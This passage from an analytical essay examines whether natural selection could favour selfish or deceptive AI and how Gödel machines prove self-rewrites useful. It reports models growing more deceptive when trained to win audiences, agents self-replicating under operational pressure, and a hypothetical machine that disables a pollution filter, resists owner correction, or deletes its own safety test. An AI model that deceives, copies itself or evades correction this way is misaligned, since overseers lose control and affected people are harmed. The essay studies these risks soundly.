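Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Cov(w, z) is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its descendants, so this term covers every change between parent and offspring, including deliberate corrections by developers.

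Suppose that half of all models deceive their users, and that these leave 10 per cent more descendants than the rest. The deceptive share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. If developers also find and correct the deception in a tenth of the deceptive models' descendants, the share instead falls to 47.1 per cent. It eventually falls to zero if they correct at least one in eleven in every generation. So deception may not spread even if it gives models a competitive advantage, because the outcome also depends on how reliably people notice and remove it.

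### Hendrycks's case for selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will act in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish in this sense.

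For the first step, he describes how people could gradually lose control over which systems multiply. At first, a company checks everything its AI writes. After months or years without errors, it saves money by no longer checking, and it gives the AI open-ended tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, instead of detailed orders. Competition pushes its rivals to do the same. Once AIs also develop the next AIs, the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation, and many generations could pass in a few minutes.

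This is a scenario rather than evidence, but Hendrycks also points to a trend of developers giving up some understanding and control at each stage in exchange for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models have picked up abilities that their developers didn't anticipate. The trend supports the claim that competition can erode a property people want, but it is weak evidence about selfishness, since a system can be opaque without gaining anything at its users' expense.

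The second step relies on comparing pairs of agents. One agent has orders never to break the law, and another has orders not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it should do at least as well. Similarly, an AI that a company can't run its daily operations without is more likely to still be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. Buyers also can't always tell a useful system from one that only appears useful, so both kinds may sell.

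Extra options don't always help an agent. Others may refuse to deal with it if they can see that it has a reason to cheat, as in Miller and colleagues' example of Alice. Hendrycks's comparison works best where misconduct is hard to detect or where the fines are smaller than the profits.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts the result from what blind selection does to wild animals. Dogs also meet the minimal definition, since they vary in temperament, inherit it, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

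Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems so far domesticated by that criterion. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could select AIs for killing, much as people bred some dogs for fighting.

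The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, there is plenty of variation, small changes usually have small effects, copying is very accurate but not perfect, and success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. AI development fits this description rather badly. Developers make large, planned changes, and they borrow ideas from rival companies, so a model's traits come from many lines at once. Borrowing doesn't rule out natural selection, since bacteria also swap genes across lines, but it means a useful trait can spread even if the model that first had it leaves no descendants.

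One objection to the comparison with dogs is that an AI could work out what people are selecting for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection is circular. For natural selection to be responsible, the deception would also have to build up over many generations without developers reacting. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would scheme to protect itself, but deception could also spread without scheming. If people reward answers that look right to them, training can favour a model that misleads them, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

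Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition has to make a technology less safe. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its developers don't understand how it works, but they point out that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. Those breeders did sometimes produce poisonous potatoes, however. The comparison with airlines seems to depend mostly on how visible failures are, since plane crashes are widely reported but a customer may never learn that a sales pitch was false.

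### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience does the selecting. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one.

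El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, they kept the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. For each job they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o judged whether the resulting messages contained false or harmful content.

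The table gives their results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing useful would win about 50 per cent of its contests against the untrained version.

| Job and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
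| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For Qwen's social media posts the rate nearly tripled, but still fewer than one post in twenty contained disinformation. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, so the extra falsehoods can't have helped much.

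The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones, though El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. Human participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

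The experiment poses a difficulty for Boudry and Friederich. Nobody wanted false claims, but training on what an audience liked usually made them more common, so people who do the selecting may not get what they want. Still, the experiment isn't an example of selfish AIs outcompeting others. The competing variants were messages rather than models, and winning gave the models no copies or computing power of their own. El and Zou controlled the whole process, and a developer could probably have used the same method to select for accuracy by discarding false messages before training.

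### Reproduction without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. Blind selection could then produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. How likely this is depends on whether AIs can reproduce on their own and whether they would.

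The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, using a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tasks compared, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate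 itself or that it would try.

Later models have done better at installing copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that models instructed to do so could copy a complete working model onto other machines, and that some copies made further copies. However, the test machines were deliberately vulnerable, and the closed commercial models copied an open model's weights rather than their own.

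It is less clear whether models would copy themselves unasked. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts when it published its report. But *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents on ordinary jobs in a realistic server cluster, such as balancing the load or keeping a service running, and according to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. These findings may not conflict, since starting more copies of a service is a normal way to handle heavy traffic, and an agent might copy itself just to finish its job. Selection depends less on the motive than on whether the copies last and make more copies, and people can shut down the extra copies on a managed cluster.

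Making copies also isn't enough to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes an attempt to meet them with tiny models in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access. Each model had learned to output a text, its "genome". The sandbox ran this text as a program, which trained a new model to output the same text. Language models choose each piece of their output partly at random, so these models sometimes made mistakes, which acted as mutations. One model changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment that didn't affect the program, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

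A further experiment added selection by giving each of 100 poor copiers the same computation budget. Models that needed less computation to train left more offspring, and those that copied more accurately left more working offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. In an earlier run that chose parents by speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. The population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring couldn't replicate.

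Traits that didn't affect reproduction decayed. One line of models carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about the full set. Selection wouldn't protect final goals from copying errors either if, as Christiano's argument suggests, a patient paperclip maximiser and a patient philanthropist multiply equally fast. Exact copying would protect both goals. Unlike an organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, but it would then have to improve by deliberate redesign instead of mutation.

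It would be hard to do the same with large models. Training a new model on its parent's output took billions of tokens (pieces of text) and days of computing, even when the parent was one of the smallest pre-trained language models, and the new model gained only part of its parent's knowledge. Having models copy their own weights with small random changes takes much less computing, but the tiny models that did this either broke down, stopped changing, or adapted slightly and then stalled. The experiments didn't include copying a large model and fine-tuning the copy, which may be the most practical route because it needs only one fine-tuning run per generation.

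Boudry and Friederich doubt that AIs would evolve blindly even if they escaped human control, because intelligent systems could plan their own improvements instead of relying on trial and error. This argument is convincing for a single system, but if many systems compete, each could plan its own changes while nobody plans the overall result. The agents in Miller and colleagues' hyper-competition also have foresight, but it doesn't protect their goals unless they coordinate, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee coordination.

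Lewontin's conditions currently hold for AI products, which differ, inherit traits from older products, and get more successors if they please customers and developers. Selection among products favours whatever buyers and developers reward, including things they reward by mistake. It is much less clear that the conditions hold for autonomous agents. Agents differ, and an exact copy inherits everything, but none of these tests shows unsupervised agents leaving more or fewer lasting copies because of their own traits. For the contest Schmidhuber describes, self-improvers would have to get and keep resources without anyone choosing to buy or run them.

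## How a machine that changes itself only after a proof works

Whether a self-improving system that requires proof would fall behind its rivals depends partly on what it has to prove, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine specifies exactly. In *Gödel Machines* (2003; fifth version, December 2006), Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine similarly contains a description of its own program and proves theorems about what would happen if it changed that program.

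### The solver, the searcher and the switch

The machine's software, p, starts with two parts. The problem solver, e, interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite p that it can prove useful. Both run on the same computer, so the solver loses whatever time the searcher uses. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, also mentions a scheduler that divides the time between the two. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

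A rewrite takes four steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, which would change p if it ran.
2. The searcher tries to prove that running switchprog has higher utility than leaving p as it is.
3. A routine called check() confirms that the proof ends in a theorem of the right form and that there is still time to act on it.
4. If so, check() changes a single bit, called switchbit, from 0 to 1 and hands control to switchprog.

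Switchprog can then rewrite nearly everything in the machine's memory, including the solver, the searcher and check() itself. The exceptions are a few parts that belong to the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data.

Schmidhuber uses proofs instead of trials because the machine has only one life, and a program's value can depend on everything that happens until that life ends. A complete trial of one program would take the machine's whole life, but the machine can check a proof quickly.

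### Utility and the axioms

Time passes in cycles, from 1 to T, the end of the machine's life. The machine may not know T in advance. In each cycle it receives a reward r, a number that arrives as part of its input. If s is the content of its memory and Env is the state of its environment, a typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

The utility function u is the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life, given its present state and surroundings. It depends on μ, the probability distribution that governs the environment's behavior. The machine can work without μ itself, but it needs a set M of distributions that includes μ. Anything that prolongs the machine's life can raise u, because it leaves more time to collect reward. People can also choose a different function, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can state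 it formally.

To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms. Schmidhuber lists six kinds, and one of his examples shows what they do. A machine starts with a very general problem-solving method designed by Hutter, which has an extremely long set-up phase before it acts. But in this environment, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. Suppose that each press earns 1 and the machine can press once per cycle for a lifetime of 1,000,000 cycles.

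| Kind of axiom | What it describes | In the lever example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | A certain short loop sends a "press" signal in every cycle |
| Reward | What inputs are worth and what actions cost | A press earns 1 and nothing else earns anything |
| Environment | How the world can respond to the machine's outputs | The lever keeps working |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings | The rules for adding up expected rewards |
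| Initial state | The memory at the start, including the software | The solver is in its set-up phase and isn't pressing |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise total reward up to cycle 1,000,000 |

Schmidhuber points to programs that can print their own full text as evidence that a program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that a finite text can't contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program has to store a description of its main body and code that expands this description into the full program.

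The searcher has six instructions for building a proof. They add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem to free memory, propose a switchprog, call check(), or turn an observation of the machine's own memory into a theorem. The last instruction might produce the theorem that bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. It is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output, but it does nothing if the bits might change while it reads them. None of the six can insert a step that doesn't follow from the axioms and observations, so the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof line by line.

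### What the machine has to prove

The proof must end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown", so the two sides describe the same machine in the same environment at cycle t₁, except for one bit. On the left, the bit is 1 and switchprog takes over. On the right, the bit is 0 and the machine continues to run p, which includes searching for other switchprogs. The cycle t₁ must be slightly in the future because checking takes time. If too little time remains before t₁, the machine doesn't switch.

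In the lever example, suppose switchprog would replace p with the loop that presses the lever, and that t₁ is 1,000. Switching then earns 999,000. To complete the proof, the searcher needs only an upper bound on what it would earn by continuing. Any later rewrite starts at least one cycle later, and no program can earn more than 1 per cycle, so continuing earns at most 998,999.

A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces > with ≥, so the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change is at least as good as continuing. Schmidhuber applies this version to an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that it will go hungry unless it sets off now. So it changes its plans just enough to get to the shop and leaves the route details for later.

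Small rewrites are often easier to justify than a complete redesign. For example, the machine might find a way to double the speed of one routine in its proof searcher. It could then prove that switching to the faster routine is worth the brief interruption, without calculating the utility of switching or of not switching.

### Why it doesn't settle for the first improvement

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses whether a machine should accept the first rewrite it can prove useful or wait for a much better one. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them, and that the machine's utility function can be stated formally. Under these assumptions, if the machine has proved a target theorem about a switchprog, running that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. If the machine has proved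 only the relaxed theorem, running the switchprog has at least as much utility as waiting.

The proof depends on the right-hand side of the target theorem including the value of any rewrites the searcher would find later. Suppose that the present software would earn 100 if the machine never rewrote it, and that the searcher has found a rewrite, A, that would earn 110. Suppose also that the searcher would go on to find a better rewrite, B, and that waiting for B would earn 125 in total. The target theorem for A then compares 110 with 125, not with 100, so it is false. As long as the machine can't prove false theorems, it won't switch to A, and whenever it does prove the target theorem for a rewrite, waiting can't be better than switching.

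The axioms must also be true of the machine and its environment for the guarantee to hold, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the hardware axioms describe a chip as twice as fast as it really is, the machine might correctly derive a theorem that is false of the computer. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

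"Global" also has a limited meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite with whatever the present searcher would otherwise find, using its own axioms in the time available. It doesn't rule out a better program, since the machine ignores any improvement it can't prove.

The target theorem also takes later rewrites into account, because switching to A would have lower utility if A went on to rewrite itself badly. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no second system to supervise how it improves itself, and no third system to supervise the second. But accounting for later rewrites makes the proof harder, because the machine has to reason about successors that will do their own reasoning. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

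### How the machine searches for a proof

The initial searcher uses a version of Universal Search, a method invented by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can write a very long proof, so this can be much faster than listing all proofs in order of length.

Each technique w has a probability P(w), which determines its share of the search time. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long, one choice is P(w) = K^(−l(w)), which favours short techniques. The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, the machine runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i P(w) steps.

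For example, suppose there are three techniques, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In phase 1, only the first runs, for 1 step. In phase 2, the first gets 2 steps and the second gets 1. In phase 3, the three get 4, 2 and 1. After each run, the machine undoes whatever the technique wrote in its temporary memory, and in the next phase it restarts the technique with twice as many steps.

The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. If a technique needs f steps to write its proof, it succeeds in the first phase in which 2^i P(w) is at least f. The search up to that point takes fewer than 4f/P(w) steps. If P(w) is low, finding the proof can therefore take very many steps, even if the technique is fast.

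The table shows how much this matters when the language has 16 instructions and each technique needs 1,024 steps. On the assumed computer, which performs a billion steps per second, each technique would take about a microsecond by itself.

| Length of technique | Probability | Maximum steps in the search | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 1 in 1 million | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
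| 10 instructions | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 15 instructions | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 75,000 years |

Schmidhuber describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity. If some technique w takes f(k) steps to write a proof of difficulty k, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f(k). The constant, roughly 1/P(w), doesn't grow as the proofs get harder, so the usual notation, O(f(k)), omits it. But the constant matters for a system that has to compete, because the system might wait 75,000 years for a proof that takes a microsecond to write.

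The machine can reduce the constant. Once a technique has succeeded, the searcher can store it and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with the stored one. If the first five instructions of a ten-instruction technique are in storage, the searcher only has to find the other five, which would take seconds rather than weeks. The machine can also rewrite the searcher. Schmidhuber considers this the main advantage over Hutter's methods, whose proof searchers can't change. He estimates the constant slowdowns of Hutter's methods at typically far more than 10^1000.

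The machine has to find its first improvement using the proof searcher it starts with. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which useful theorems people should supply as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

### What a rewrite preserves

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but only after it has proved that the new function is better according to the old one. It couldn't give itself a bogus function that assigns enormous rewards to doing nothing, because the target theorem uses the present function, under which doing nothing earns very little. The same requirement protects it from goal drift, since a code change that happened to shift its goal would need a proof that the change was better by the old goal.

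The original function may not survive, however. A Gödel machine could enter an alliance like the one that eventually led Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips. Its proof would have to account for a possible later threat, because the target theorem covers later rewrites, but the alliance could still be worth the risk. The change only has to raise expected utility under the original function, so the machine can end up with a goal that scores very badly under that function.

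The machine can also delete its proof searcher. In the lever example, it could use the cycles it spends looking for proofs to press the lever instead, so the best rewrite removes the searcher. The machine would then be unable to recover if the lever broke and the environment axiom turned out to be false. Schmidhuber regards environments like this as uninteresting, and in many others he expects the machine to keep the searcher and only make it faster.

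A Gödel machine's ability to delete its proof searcher matters for Oesterheld's objection, because the machine isn't required to be cautious. The target theorem is about expected reward, and a gamble can have a high expected reward. If the axioms described its competitors well enough, the machine might prove that it would do better by switching to software that improves itself through tests and guesses. After the switch, it would change itself without needing proofs.

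However, the machine would need to prove something about how well the unproven method would work over the rest of its life. Proving this could be as hard as the proofs it was trying to avoid, and its competitors would already be improving while it searched. So the possibility weakens the objection in principle but may not help much in actual competition.

### Useful to the machine and safe for people

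In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine with a life of 100 years might rewrite itself to spend ten of them building faster computers out of the physical resources around it. If it earned no reward during those ten years, it would still earn more in total as long as the new computers raised its yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent. The target theorem doesn't require the machine to consider who else needs those resources unless that requirement is part of u.

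"Proved useful" therefore means only "useful according to u". Suppose the owner of a chemical plant puts a Gödel machine in charge and makes its reward equal to the plant's profit. The plant earns 98 a day with a filter on its waste pipe and 100 without it. If there are no fines, the machine can prove that it should rewrite its control program to switch the filter off, and the proof may be correct even though the change pollutes the river.

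The machine would preserve this goal just as reliably as a good one. A mistake in u is therefore harder to fix, because the machine has no reason to correct it and, based on Omohundro's argument about drives, may have a reason to stop the owner from doing so.

One remedy is to require a second proof for every rewrite. Let C be a condition that people care about, such as "the waste stays below the legal limit". The machine would then have to prove the target theorem and also that, for every distribution μ in M,

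P_μ(C holds in every cycle from t₁ to T, given that the machine switches) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk that people are willing to accept, such as one in a million. The rewrite that switches the filter off would pass the first test and fail the second.

Because the condition is separate from u, no amount of profit makes up for an unacceptable risk. If u instead included a fine of 1,000 for each breach of the limit, the machine would still breach it whenever that earned more than 1,000. But somebody has to state the condition formally, and it protects only what it mentions. It also gives the machine more to prove, so the machine will accept fewer rewrites and probably improve more slowly. And it restricts only changes, so it does nothing about a machine that is already polluting the river.

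The machine could also rewrite the code that performs the second test. If the condition covers every cycle until T, deleting the test doesn't get around the condition, because the proof has to cover whatever the machine does afterwards. Proofs about such a long period are likely to be hard. A weaker condition could cover only the period until the next rewrite, but it would have to require each new version to keep the test.

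Zhang and colleagues argue that no rule inside a fully self-modifying program can be completely firm. They prove that such a program can turn into any other program through a series of changes, including changes to the part that evaluates changes. They conclude that a firm rule needs a boundary outside the program, in hardware, other software or an institution, that the program can't alter. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows what is possible for such programs in general, not that a Gödel machine with a strict test would ever remove that test. But an outside boundary would still help if some of the machine's axioms were wrong.

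Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built a boundary of this sort on a small scale. Their agent solves mathematical problems in Lean, a programming language with software that checks proofs. The agent can rewrite its own workflow, prompts and tools, but the proof checker and the scoring run in a separate program that it may not edit. That program rejects commands that would make Lean accept an unproved claim, and it undoes or rejects attempts to tamper with its files. Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the best agents solved rose unevenly from 12.7 to 45.1 per cent.

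So a self-improver can make progress with a fixed checker. But in this system the proofs are about mathematical problems, and nobody proves that the agent's changes to itself are useful. The agent gets more descendants if it solves more problems. A Gödel machine with a fixed checker would also lose the guarantee of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which relies on the machine being able to modify all of its software. A competitor without a fixed checker could speed up parts that this machine would have to leave alone.

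### Whether anyone has built one

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and initial proof searcher.

By 2013 Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change themselves. On an ordinary desktop computer, it gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. He considered this part of the problem solved, but said that building an actual Gödel machine was ongoing work. He was still working out how to describe Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight was running. He also wanted to see how existing theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contained the prover itself.

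Several recent systems have "Gödel" in their names but don't require proofs of utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls that requirement impractical and uses tests instead. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that limits the risk of accepting bad changes over a whole series, and acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, presents its system as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. The Decoder, an AI news site, described the system as a step towards a true Gödel machine.

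The systems that carry Gödel's name today change themselves without first proving that the change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper from September, describes a feasible implementation as elusive "until the advent of powerful LLM agents", but it goes on to explain that the Darwin Gödel Machine relaxes the proof requirement to empirical validation. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that practical systems have replaced the original guarantee with statistical estimates.

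## What the demand for proof costs in speed

Oesterheld argues that risk-taking AIs can improve faster because the changes that probably work include all those that provably work, and many more. He adds that testing a program generally seems a lot easier than verifying it formally.

The comparison leaves open how much the extra changes are worth and how many of them do harm. Suppose that two systems each face 100 possible changes. Sixty would make a system 1 per cent more capable, and the other 40 would damage it. The verified improver can prove that five of the good changes work, so it makes those five. The unverified improver uses a test that passes 90 per cent of good changes and 10 per cent of bad ones, so it makes 54 good changes and four bad ones. If both start with a capability of 1, the outcome depends on how much damage each bad change does:

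| Damage from each bad change | Verified improver | Unverified improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| 11.5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.70 |

The unverified improver would do better than this if it could notice and reverse a bad change, and much worse if a single bad change could destroy it. The table also leaves out goal drift, because a system can become more capable while its goals drift. The set comparison applies only to an AI that accepts proofs as well as tests, since a test can reject a change that a proof would have shown to be good.

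A system that changes itself only after a proof can lose speed in three ways. Some good changes have no proof, the system has trouble proving that it can rely on a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own, and finding a proof takes time even when one exists.

### Good changes that have no proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. These could include statements that a particular rewrite of the machine's code would be useful. Schmidhuber accepts in *Gödel Machines* that his machine has to forgo such rewrites.

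Oesterheld relies more on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as "sorts every list correctly", not properties of its text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program sorts correctly, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is unsolvable. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts correctly if and only if M stops on w, so an algorithm that could check the sorting could also tell whether M stops.

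Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because a designer doesn't need an algorithm that works for every program. Oesterheld himself grants that an AI could limit itself to the changes it can prove correct, and he cites a discussion of this between Mark Waser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, even if programs in general are not. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the use of Rice's theorem in the paper CSER was answering. He finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether an algorithm could decide if a machine is, say, moral or contained.

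How much a system loses by making only changes it can prove depends on whether a change it can't prove usually has a provable substitute that works almost as well. Testing for prime numbers is an encouraging example. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the test is certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved, is true. A verified improver that needed large primes for encryption couldn't adopt it. Michael Rabin soon modified the test to use random numbers and proved that each round wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. The chance that a composite number passes 40 rounds is therefore below 1 in 10²⁴. The verified improver could adopt Rabin's version by proving that errors are this unlikely, and it would lose very little.

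This works because people usually write a program for reasons they can state, and those reasons can become a proof. Most correct programs of this kind plausibly have a provable equivalent that needs only slightly more resources. This is much less plausible for neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on its examples, and nobody can say why each weight has the value it does. If the best improvements are new sets of weights, a verified improver may have to forgo most of them.

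### Trusting a successor that reasons as strongly

Suppose an agent, A, opens a valve only after proving in a formal theory T that doing so is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule on faster hardware. Since A knows how B works, A can prove that B won't open the valve unless T proves that opening it is safe. But A wants to know that opening the valve will be safe, which requires a further step from "T proves that it is safe" to "it is safe".

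Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can hardly ever take this step. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem then states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So A can prove "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe" only if A can already prove that opening the valve is safe. A would have to prove each of B's possible actions safe in advance, so there would be little point in building B to think about them.

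Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The title compares a sequence of agents, each approving the next, to identical tiles covering a floor. One simple way to build such a sequence is to have each successor use a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₁₀₀₀ can trust a successor using T₉₉₉, which can trust one using T₉₉₈.

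This sequence ends after 1,000 successors, so a system that rewrote itself once a minute would reach the end in less than 17 hours. Each successor has to use a weaker proof system than the one before, which is odd for self-improvement. The loss of strength probably wouldn't matter much before the sequence ends, though, because ordinary proofs about software need nothing stronger than arithmetic.

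Later work found ways to avoid the decline, but with drawbacks. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents whose deductive power never falls below a level set at the start. He proposes another solution, which replaces truth with the weaker notion of what an agent can justifiably assert. He also suggests that A could let B think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean rewriting only certain parts of its code. Such limited changes are easier to justify, but a rival that could rewrite all of its code would have more improvements available.

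One can also change what the agents believe about themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true, who never believe contradictions and who have strong evidence for their beliefs, but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem isn't derivable in their logic. But strong evidence is weaker than proof, so such an agent wouldn't be a verified improver in the strict sense.

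*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explores a more radical replacement for proof, an estimator that revises its estimate of a quantity as it reads heuristic arguments. Such an estimator might trust itself, in the sense that it would revise its estimate on evidence that a good argument exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but studying it properly requires a much clearer idea of how the estimator would work.

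It is unclear how badly this affects a Gödel machine. Bill Hibbard observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents don't maximise utility. They act only if they can prove that a fixed goal will follow, whereas a Gödel machine compares two expected utilities. The obstacle may be mild for a rewrite that lets the proof searcher find the same proofs sooner, since the machine would rely on the same theory whether or not it switched. A rewrite that introduced new axioms would be much harder to justify.

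### Recent impossibility results

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their result depends heavily on how they define them:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
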